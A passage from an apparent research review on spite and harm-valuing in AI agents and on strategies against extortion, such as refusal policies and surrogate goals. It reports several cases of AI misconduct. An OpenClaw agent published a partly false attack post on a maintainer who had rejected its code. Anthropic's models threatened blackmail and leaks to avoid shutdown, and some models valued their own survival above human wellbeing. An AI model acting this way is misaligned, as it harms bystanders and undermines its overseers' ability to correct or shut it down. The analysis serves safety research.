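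Agents also sometimes punish without a grievance. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute to a common pot and can then punish one another. Some agents punished whoever had contributed the most. People do this too, and the usual explanation is revenge for earlier punishment. But the agents did it in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge, and in later rounds the correlation between the punishment they received and the punishment they gave was close to zero (between −0.13 and +0.12). The agents may have been reacting to whichever number stood out. That would look like spite, but it fits better with how little their punishment depended on what others had done to them.

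AI agents can turn aggressive in a competitive setting without special training. In a survival simulation, *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) gave some agents a prompt that stressed their own survival and reproduction but didn't tell them to attack each other. One of them reasoned that another agent of its own type would compete with it, concluded that it "Must eliminate agent_8 first", and attacked repeatedly, although its victim never hit back. This agent attacked to remove a competitor, which is what Macé and colleagues expect competition to encourage. Its aggression would be spite only if it continued when the agent had nothing to compete for.

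### Deleting photographs for no gain

Punishment games can't isolate spite, because the victim has usually done something wrong or stands in the player's way. The money-burning experiments on people were designed to remove those other reasons for harming someone. The nearest equivalent for language models is in *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which gave models a choice between two buttons and described what each one did. One button deleted the user's poems and the photographs of their children, and the model gained nothing by pressing it.

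The study focused mainly on pain. The researchers compared a model's internal activity on sentences about pain with its activity on other sentences, and found a pattern that corresponds to pain. They added this pattern to the model while it chose between two options, and also tried random patterns of the same strength as a check. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model made by Alibaba, chose the first option in each pair.

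| Choice | Nothing added | Random pattern | Pain pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photographs, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photographs, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photographs, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 75% |
| Send the user a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 0% |

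A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, so deleting every copy of them would destroy it.

Tagliabue and colleagues don't interpret the last column as a preference for harm, even though the model chose a cruel deletion over a harmless one, and they have good reasons. The model chose to destroy itself as readily as the photographs. It showed no preference for deceiving the user, which a spiteful agent might also enjoy. They also asked it which button would be better to press and which would be worse. A sadist should call the harmful button better and the harmless one worse, but the model never gave that pair of answers. On 52% of the prompts, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions. When they made the pattern 50% stronger, the model's choices began to depend on the buttons' positions.

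Noise alone doesn't fully explain the result either. A model that had merely stopped weighing consequences would choose each button about half the time, but something about the harmful description attracted the choice. The pattern seems to have made the model fixate on destructive wording, whatever the question was.

The first column is the better guide to how a model behaves when nobody interferes with it, and there the model almost never chose harm. Tagliabue and colleagues also gave it conversations in which the user had insulted or manipulated it, without adding any pattern. In 560 of these trials, it never chose the button that deleted the photographs. This is the most direct evidence against vengefulness in a language model, but they warn that deleting a family's photographs is an extreme option and that a model might choose milder revenge. They had also retrained the model to stop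 denying that it could feel pain, and the model, Qwen 2.5, dates from 2024. The model never had to give up anything to choose the harmful button, so the experiment can't show how much it would give up to cause harm.

### An agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. The volunteer, Shambaugh, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free Python library for drawing charts. The project requires every contribution of new code to involve a human who understands the change. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a small improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request.

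The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a post on its own blog that named him and accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Some details in the post were false. In a second post, the agent listed the lessons it had learned, including "Fight back". Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, summarised the incident independently at the time and notes that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to its post. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later apologised. Shambaugh says it kept submitting code to other projects.

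The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work alone. Shambaugh thought it unlikely that a human had told it to attack him. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent's owner later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The owner had switched it between several companies' models and left it running for six days after the attack.

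The agent's post looks like anger at a refusal, from an agent that had shown no ill will before. Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which would make the harm a means to an end. Imitation of a character also explains much of the post, since programmers often write angry posts about gatekeepers, and this one had the usual accusations and aggrieved tone. A lasting grudge is the least likely explanation, given the apology. The owner also kept changing the model, so it is unclear whose preference the grudge would have been.

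Shambaugh argues that it makes no difference to the target whether an agent is only playing a part, just as it doesn't matter whether a burglar is a career criminal or just trying it out. He is right about the damage once an attack has started, but the difference can matter before then, because an agent that attacks only to get its code accepted has no reason to attack someone it knows will never accept it. The project already had a rule against unsupervised agents, and it didn't prevent the attack. A policy can't deter an agent that hasn't read it or ignores it. Publishing the post also took the agent almost no effort, so even a faint motive would have been enough.

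The agent never said beforehand what it would do if Shambaugh refused. Anthropic's 2025 experiments give a clearer example of a threat. As Shambaugh summarises them, Anthropic's models tried to avoid a shutdown by threatening to expose extramarital affairs, leaking confidential information and taking lethal actions. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

A model that threatens to expose someone's affair to avoid being shut down benefits if the person gives in, and it needn't care whether the affair comes out. If it knew that the shutdown would go ahead regardless, it would gain nothing by making the threat or carrying it out. Exposing the affair after the decision was irrevocable would be much better evidence of vengefulness than the threat itself, although a model could also do this by imitating stories, in which blackmailers usually keep their word.

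### How likely is a stable preference for harm?

None of these experiments has shown a stable preference for harm. The misaligned models resemble fictional villains and recover after a little retraining, the punishing models apply a crude idea of fairness, and the model that deleted photographs did so only while researchers were altering its internal activity. Buhler, who studies the danger, thinks it very unlikely by default that any agent would create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism.

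Models may be acquiring firmer preferences of other kinds, which is a reason for caution. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* summarises the Center's research on whether a model's choices fit a single consistent ranking of outcomes. The fit improved as models grew larger. Some models valued people in certain countries more than people in others, or valued their own continued existence above the wellbeing of some humans. Valuing a person too little is callous rather than spiteful, but if larger models hold their preferences more consistently, a spiteful preference that did arise in one might last longer than the villainous personas that a hundred training examples can remove.

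Emergent misalignment also suggests that bad traits cluster in models, roughly as they do in people. A developer who never rewards cruelty could still get some of it by rewarding carelessness or dishonesty. Imitation can also be harmful, because an agent that consistently plays a vengeful character and has access to somebody's email will do what a vengeful person would do. A different prompt might change the character, but the target usually doesn't control the prompt.

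The absence of evidence is also only weak evidence that AI systems do not value harm, because hardly anyone has run the right test. In most of the games, the models gave up points that were useless to them. A better experiment would give an agent a task that it reliably works to complete, and let it sacrifice part of that task to hurt a stranger who had done nothing to provoke it. Researchers would then vary the size of the sacrifice, the prompt and whether the agent had reason to think anyone was watching. If the agent kept making the sacrifice as these conditions changed, that would be hard to explain as anything other than a preference for harm.

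### Training against spite

Macé and colleagues propose several changes to training, most of which follow from the ways they think spite could arise:

- Developers could judge agents by their own scores and not by whether they beat the others.
- They could reward agents a little for benefiting one another.
- They could replace contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills.
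- They could avoid games like Chicken, in which an agent does better if others expect it to be reckless.
- They could filter pointless retaliation out of the human behaviour that systems copy, or tell the people who provide it what to avoid.
- They could search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there, which would also catch punishments that ordinary training never tests.

Some of these measures would take little effort, but others could get in the way of useful work. For example, some proposals for making AI safe rely on contests, such as a debate between two systems before a human judge. Developers also want agents to punish cheating sometimes, because an agent that never does is easy to cheat. Developers would need a test that distinguishes punishment meant to deter from punishment the agent wants to inflict for its own sake, and Macé and colleagues say no good test exists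 yet.

The work on emergent misalignment also points to a more specific kind of training data to check. Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that bad advice in the form of questions and answers does more damage than stories about villains, and there is far less of it. If such stories were enough to make a model malicious, developers would have to remove a large part of literature from its training data. Wang and colleagues found that insecure code caused misalignment only when it made up about three-quarters of the training examples, but bad health advice did so at a quarter. The toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, so developers could use it as an early warning.

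It is uncertain whether such changes would last. Macé and colleagues focus mainly on cases where developers have failed to give an AI system the goals they intended. If the aims it picks up early in training become fixed as its final goals, keeping spite out early could have a lasting effect. However, a system that already had its own goals and understood its training might behave well only to get through it, and later changes to the training would then alter its behaviour but not its goals. If the early stages matter little, what developers reward throughout training matters more. Macé and colleagues don't claim to know which of these possibilities is right, and they are not confident that developers can reduce spite in a system that already has unintended goals.

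Making an AI system less spiteful could also make it easier to exploit. In Baumann's example, Alice threatens to ruin Bob, who can press a button that destroys $2,000 of her money at a cost of $1,000 to himself. Once she has ruined him, he gains nothing by pressing it, so she has reason to fear the button only if he would press it out of spite. If he stopped being spiteful and she found out, she could threaten him at less risk to herself. An AI system that represents people's interests could similarly lose out to competitors who expect it to be forgiving.

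Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know what shaped the system's preferences or may have committed to a strategy that doesn't depend on those preferences. They also think their changes will matter most for systems that don't behave as their developers intended, and people have little reason to protect such a system from exploitation. They conclude that reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

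The reply about ignorance is reasonable, but it weakens one of their other arguments. If other agents can't tell how spiteful a system is, spite is useless as a commitment device, and training would not favour it for that reason. The reply and the argument can both hold only if agents can judge each other's spite better during training than after release. That is plausible, since agents in training may meet thousands of times, while a stranger may meet the finished system once.

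Buhler also thinks developers might try to reduce sadism alone, because some spite may be worth keeping to protect an agent from bullies, and sadism doesn't offer that protection. An agent can protect itself from instrumental threateners without spite or sadism, by reliably refusing their threats.

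## What a refusal policy costs when some threateners are undeterred

Nobody knows what share of potential threateners would do the harm regardless of the target's response. A target choosing a policy can still work out how large that share would have to be before refusing everyone became the worse choice. That threshold depends mainly on how much he would lose by conceding compared with how much he would lose if the harm were done.

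### Refusing everyone or paying everyone

Suppose many people have a button like Alice's that they could use against Bob. Let s now be the share of them who strongly value harm. The rest are instrumental. Bob can't tell which are which, so he has to treat them all alike.

If everyone believes that he will refuse, the instrumental threateners leave him alone. The harm-valuing ones press their buttons anyway, so for each potential threatener, refusal costs him on average

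s × H.

If he always concedes, everyone makes a demand and he loses D each time. The instrumental threateners then spare him. The harm-valuing ones keep their promise to spare him with probability r, so conceding costs him

D + s × (1 − r) × H.

Refusal is the cheaper policy if

s < D / (r × H).

With the usual figures for Alice and Bob, if 5% of threateners strongly value harm and all threateners keep their promises, refusal costs $500 and conceding costs $1,000. If 20% strongly value harm, refusal costs $2,000 and conceding still costs $1,000.

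| Loss from conceding (D) | Loss from the harm (H) | Chance that a harm-valuer keeps the promise (r) | Share above which conceding is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 100% | 10% |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 50% | 20% |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% | None: refusal is never worse |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 10% | 1% |

If only one in ten harm-valuing threateners keeps the promise, Bob pays $1,000 for a one in ten chance of saving $10,000. On average, he breaks even if everyone who threatens him values harm, and he loses money if any of them are instrumental.

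When the harm is very large and the demand is small, even a few undeterred threateners make refusal a bad policy. The 0.1% in the fourth row is also the error rate at which functional decision theory stops recommending refusal in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail example. The undeterred blackmailers in that example wrongly expected payment and felt no malice, but a target who refuses loses the same amount whether the blackmailer is mistaken or malicious. The experiments on money-burning are far too crude to show whether one person in a thousand would make a real sacrifice to ruin a stranger.

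But a threatener who knew that Bob would pay to save $1,000,000 would be unlikely to ask for only $1,000. If she asked for $100,000, the limit would go back up to 10%. Bob could announce that he will pay small demands and refuse large ones, but then he would be relying on refusal again, and everyone would ask for the largest sum he was willing to pay.

This comparison is a new and deliberately simple model. It makes several assumptions:

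- Everyone with a button knows Bob's policy and acts on it.
- Each person makes one demand, and all of them ask for the same thing.
- Instrumental threateners always keep their promises.
- Every harm-valuing person has one opportunity to do the harm and takes it if Bob refuses.
- Nobody falls between the two groups. Someone whom an expected refusal would deter counts as instrumental, even if she has a temper, and someone whom the announcement of a refusal policy would provoke counts as harm-valuing.
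- Bob cares only about his average loss. If the harm would kill or bankrupt him, he might accept a worse average to avoid it.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, reaches a similar limit using a model in which the target doesn't know what the threatener would gain or lose by carrying out the threat. She carries it out if she wouldn't lose by it, perhaps because it would help her reputation. The target does best to concede if he would lose less by conceding than the harm multiplied by the chance that she would carry out the threat. This is the same as the condition above when r is 100%. However, Baumann's target is already facing a threat when he decides, so his policy can't affect who threatens him.

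### If concessions attract more threateners, or refusal deters fewer

The model assumes the same number of potential threateners under both policies, but people who hear that Bob pays may decide to threaten him too. Suppose each payment attracts an average of 0.5 new instrumental threateners, and Bob pays them as well, which attracts more. The number of payments then doubles, and the limit rises from 10% to 20%. If the average is 0.9, there are ten times as many payments and refusal is never worse.

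Sandler estimated that governments faced about one more kidnapping for each hostage they freed by conceding. At that rate, a government that conceded every time would have to keep conceding indefinitely. His data come from governments that conceded in roughly a fifth of cases or fewer, so they don't show what would happen if one always conceded. They suggest that a target who ignores how his concessions affect others could badly underestimate the harm of conceding. Some of that harm may also fall on other people, and Bob would leave it out if he thought only of himself.

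Refusal costs more when deterrence is imperfect. Suppose Bob's policy stops only 90% of instrumental threateners, and 5% of those who threaten him anyway carry out the threat, either from anger or because they have committed themselves to it. If H is $10,000, this adds about $50 to the cost of refusal per potential threatener. If H is $1,000,000, it adds about $5,000, which is five times the cost of conceding to a $1,000 demand, even if nobody strongly values harm. A target with that much to lose should therefore worry as much about whether threateners believe and understand his policy as about whether they are malicious.

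### Why the threats that remain look worse

A refusal policy changes who makes threats as well as how many there are. Suppose there are 1,000 potential threateners, of whom 50 are undeterred and would make a demand before doing the harm. If Bob's policy stops 90% of the other 950, 95 of them still threaten him, as do the 50 who are undeterred. He receives 145 threats, 34% of them from people who will do the harm if he refuses, although such people are only 5% of potential threateners.

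| Share of the other 950 whom refusal stops | Threats Bob receives | Share of threats from the undeterred |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 99% | About 60 | 84% |
| 100% | 50 | 100% |

The better the policy deters threats, the more dangerous the remaining ones are. Bob may wrongly conclude that threateners in general are vicious and that refusing them is reckless, because he sees only the people his policy couldn't deter. A police force or a negotiator who mostly deals with targets known to refuse could make the same mistake.

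Once Bob has received a threat, a 34% chance that the threatener is undeterred seems to justify conceding. Refusing would cost him about $3,450 on average, even if the instrumental threateners all back down. Conceding would cost him $1,000 if the undeterred keep their promises, and would still be cheaper than refusing if only three in ten of them did. Over all 145 threats, he would pay $145,000 to avoid losing $500,000.

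This reasoning undoes the policy if potential threateners can anticipate it. The 855 instrumental threateners who stayed away did so because they expected Bob to refuse. If they realise that he refuses only until somebody threatens him, all of them can come back, and he will pay $1,000,000 in total. The change is a mistake if more than 355 of them return, because at 355 he is already paying 500 people $1,000 each, which is as much as he lost by refusing.

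Bob should therefore choose his policy by the 5%, not the 34%. The 34% is partly a product of the policy, and if he stops refusing, it falls back to 5%. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions "updateless" agents, which decide this way. They choose the policy that would have looked best before any threat arrived, so they may ignore evidence that makes a particular threat more credible. But if 20% of potential threateners were undeterred and kept their promises, an updateless agent would have decided from the start to concede.

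Ignoring the 34% makes less sense if Bob's answer can't influence anyone. He may be on his deathbed, or may be sure that nobody will ever learn what he did and that no threatener could have predicted it. Conceding would then save him money without making threats more likely. Critics of functional decision theory make this point about the blackmail letter. But people are poor judges of whether a secret will stay secret, and a target who allows himself this exception will want to believe that it applies. A government with many citizens abroad, or an AI system running in thousands of copies that outsiders can test, can hardly ever claim this exception.

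Bob can act on the 34% in other ways, though. If a threat arrives, he can move his valuables, warn the police or leave town. These precautions give an instrumental threatener nothing, so they don't encourage her to make threats. The selection effect gives a target good reason to take the remaining threats more seriously, as long as he still refuses to pay.

### Conceding some of the time

Defenders of functional decision theory have suggested that a target can do better by conceding at random than by always refusing. They start from the ultimatum game. If the fair split of $10 is $5 each and someone offers you $4, you accept with a probability just below five in six. The proposer, who keeps $6 if you accept, then averages slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer, and you still get $4 most of the time.

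A target can make threats unprofitable without refusing every time. In one version of Chicken, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other driver swerves, and both lose 100 if neither does. Their fair share, if they cooperated, would be 2 each. If the target swerves 97% of the time, a driver who never swerves gets slightly less than 2 on average, and so would have done better to cooperate. They crash 3% of the time, instead of every time as they would if the target never swerved.

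Bob's highest safe probability of conceding is much lower because Alice has less to lose. By the earlier thresholds, he can concede just under a third of the time to a committed instrumental Alice, and only 9% of the time if she values his ruin at $400.

When v is above c, no probability of conceding is low enough to deter Alice. With v at $800, she gains $300 by pressing the button even if Bob never concedes. Each percentage point he adds to the chance of conceding raises her average gain by $7, assuming she spares him when he pays. If Bob never concedes, she may gain nothing by making a demand, but she then presses the button without making one.

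Bob can still reduce his losses to harm-valuing threateners by conceding at random, because he sometimes buys them off. Suppose he concedes to every threatener just under a third of the time, all threateners have committed themselves, and the harm-valuing ones keep their promises. The instrumental threateners then stay away, and each harm-valuing one costs him about $7,000 on average instead of $10,000.

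| Bob's policy, with 5% of threateners strongly valuing harm | Average cost per potential threatener |
|---|---|
| Always concede | $1,000 |
| Always refuse | $500 |
| Concede just under a third of the time | About $350 |

Random conceding therefore beats both simpler policies here, though it never deters the harm-valuing threateners. This advantage disappears if r falls to 10%, because paying a harm-valuing threatener then saves Bob no more than it costs. If he also wants to deter people who value his ruin at $400, he must concede so rarely that he saves only about 8% compared with always refusing.

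Bluffing is a bigger problem. An instrumental Alice who hasn't committed herself loses nothing when Bob refuses, so any chance of a concession gives her a reason to try. To discourage bluffs, Bob would have to concede only to people who had clearly committed themselves to the harm, and he would need to know how much they would gain and lose by carrying it out. The strategy's defenders advise refusing outright if the target knows nothing about the threatener's gains and losses, and most people threatened by a stranger are in that position. A government would also find it hard to explain to a hostage's family that it had refused to concede because of a random draw.

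### Punishment, protection and removing the means

Instead of paying or accepting the harm, Bob can try to prevent it. If 5% of potential threateners are undeterred, refusal costs him an average of $500 per potential threatener, so he should be willing to spend up to that much on anything that would stop the undeterred ones. Unlike a concession, this spending doesn't reward instrumental threateners.

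One option is punishment that raises c above v. With v at $800, an expected penalty of more than $300 would deter Alice. If police catch one offender in ten, the punishment has to be as bad for her as losing $3,000. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to be as bad as losing $30,000, and a fine can't do that because she owns only $10,000. For anonymous offenders online, catching more of them may therefore deter better than harsher sentences. Punishment also fails against people who don't think they will be caught, and against those who want to die.

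Bob could also retaliate with his own button, which would raise Alice's cost to $2,500, well above $800. But if she values his ruin at $3,000, she presses anyway, and he loses $11,000 instead of $10,000 because using his button costs him $1,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that others may be unable to tell preparations to retaliate from preparations to threaten them, and that a readiness to retaliate can escalate a conflict. It also suggests that potential targets could pledge to help one another. This would spread the burden, but each would be tempted to leave the work to the others.

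Protection can work even against a threatener who fears nothing. Suppose a lock makes Alice's button fail half the time and she still has to pay $500 for each attempt. Her average gain from the harm falls from $800 to $400, so trying now loses her $100 on average and a refusal policy can deter her again. The lock can therefore prevent all her attempts, even though it would stop only half of them. Bob could get a similar result by keeping his property in ten places, if each press reached only one of them. Alice would then have to spend $500 to destroy $1,000 of property, and she would gain only $80 from the harm.

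Protection also makes it safer to refuse threateners whom refusal doesn't deter. If it reduces Bob's loss from the harm to $5,000, conceding becomes cheaper than refusing only when more than 20% of threateners are undeterred, rather than 10%.

Removing the means to do the harm works whatever the threatener wants. The police can seize a weapon, a bank can freeze a transfer, and a platform can block a picture before it spreads. A blackmail victim can sometimes do it alone by revealing the secret first. Suppose Bob would lose $3,000 by telling his family himself and $10,000 if Alice told them. If only 5% of potential threateners are dangerous, it would be foolish for him to confess to everyone in advance. But once he receives a threat that has a 34% chance of coming from a dangerous one, waiting has an expected loss of $3,400, so confessing is slightly better, provided that Alice then has nothing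 left to reveal. An instrumental blackmailer would gain nothing from his confession. A spiteful one might enjoy having forced it, but she couldn't threaten him with the secret again.

Withholding the reaction reduces v instead. If half of the $800 comes from watching Bob's distress, and Alice knows beforehand that she won't see any, his ruin is worth only $400 to her and she has a reason not to press. Withholding the reaction doesn't deter someone who only wants him poorer. A victim who also hides his distress from friends and the police can become isolated, so he needs someone he can tell in private.

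### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann's 2017 essay *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes a different response. A target could adopt a surrogate goal, a new goal whose only purpose is to attract threats. Baumann's example is a strong wish that nobody make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener who would have said "pay me or I'll kill you" can now say "pay me or I'll make the sphere". If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, nobody is hurt.

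The target may still lose money, because he has to take threats to the sphere as seriously as he took threats to his life. Baumann doubts that people could deliberately change what they want in this way, though he wonders whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books work a little like surrogate goals. He thinks the idea suits advanced AI systems better, since their developers could build in the goal from the start.

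A surrogate goal has to meet several conditions. It shouldn't distract the target from his real goals, which is why Baumann picks an object that hardly ever occurs. The threatener has to believe that the target has the goal. It shouldn't overlap with what the target really cares about. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murders, for example, a threat to murder the target would also threaten his wish to live. It should also be about as easy to threaten as the original goal, because threats become more profitable if it is easier, and threateners will keep threatening the original if it is harder.

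In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models, using the burning of money as the surrogate. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person the model represents. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money on spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted the model to give in equally often in both versions.

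Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Extra training on examples did much better, and so did a three-step method in which the model checks whether the threat is a surrogate one, translates it into the ordinary threat, and answers the translation in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The fresh conversation matters because the model might give in less often if the prompt revealed that the threat was harmless. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the model's behaviour by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model.

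These results show that a model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one, at least when the scenario offers only two answers. The experiment contained no threateners, so it didn't test whether one would switch. The models were also old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some tended never to give in to any threat, and many gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before they could test the idea.

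### Why a surrogate may not deflect a harm-valuing threatener

Surrogate goals work because an instrumental threatener doesn't care what she threatens. Baumann assumes a threatener will choose the surrogate only if carrying out that threat would leave her better off than carrying out the original one. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the same condition in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Suppose Bob adopts the wish about the sphere, and making a sphere would cost Alice $500, the same as pressing her button.

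| Alice's motive | What she gets by pressing the button | What she gets by making the sphere | What she threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental (v = $0) | −$500 | −$500 | Either |
| Weakly harm-valuing (v = $400) | −$100 | −$500 | The button |
| Strongly harm-valuing (v = $800) | +$300 | −$500 | The button |

Bob could choose a surrogate that is cheaper to attack. If v were $400, one that cost Alice less than $100 would attract her. But it would also help the instrumental threateners, because if they have committed themselves, a $100 threat is worthwhile at a one in eleven chance of a concession, instead of one in three. If v is $800, no surrogate is cheap enough, since Alice would earn nothing from attacking even a free sphere and $300 from pressing the button.

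Baumann found a similar trade-off in a more general model, where the target doesn't know how much the threatener would lose from either threat. If the two losses are equal on average, the surrogate attracts half of all threats. By his formulas, making the surrogate more attractive can raise that share to 92%, but the expected loss of bargaining power then becomes more than three and a half times as large. He concludes that the surrogate may not be worthwhile in some cases, though it still could be if the harm is severe enough.

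The sphere might satisfy some kinds of spite, because a target who has truly adopted the surrogate goal has a preference against it. But if only Bob's AI system has that preference, someone who hates Bob has no reason to care about it. She might also dismiss a preference that he adopted as a decoy. A sadist is harder to satisfy, because the sphere would have to make the target suffer and so would no longer be harmless. Bob could at most hope for a surrogate that made him suffer less than the original harm.

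People who profit from the harm in other ways may also ignore a surrogate. A hostage taker who wants press coverage won't get much by making a lump of platinum. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example of someone who claims to dread a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. A punch can also knock him out and stop him fighting back, so his opponent may still prefer it. His opponent would also probably not believe him, because people guess what a stranger dislikes from what most people dislike. Others have little reason to think an agent has a surrogate goal if it never does anything to pursue it.

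Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been without it, no matter how they would have behaved. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. Two players agree to write down their moves privately and then act according to a rule based on what they both wrote. If both write "dare", they each lose 2, instead of the 9 they would have lost by actually daring. Every other pair of written moves also leaves both players at least as well off as if they had actually made those moves, so each can write down the move they would have made anyway.

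Such an agreement can't improve on a Pareto-optimal outcome, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. If Alice is instrumental, replacing the ruin of Bob with a sphere helps him at no loss to her. If she strongly values his ruin, she loses by the replacement and has no reason to agree unless he compensates her. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study agreements that include payments, and both sides could gain from one here because Bob would otherwise lose $10,000. But buying her off would give other people a reason to claim that they hate him too.

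People who use a surrogate goal may also be tempted to bargain more aggressively. Bob has less to fear from refusing once the worst outcome is a sphere, so he may refuse more often. Threateners who foresee this will go back to threatening what he really cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem, and notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

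Bob could combine a surrogate with a refusal policy. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate first, because threateners may punish a target for committing never to concede, to discourage others from doing the same. Any such punishment would then fall on the surrogate. Under the refusal policy, 145 people still threaten Bob. The surrogate could attract the 95 who only want his money, some of whom might otherwise ruin him by mistake or to keep a commitment. The 50 who want him ruined would still choose the button.
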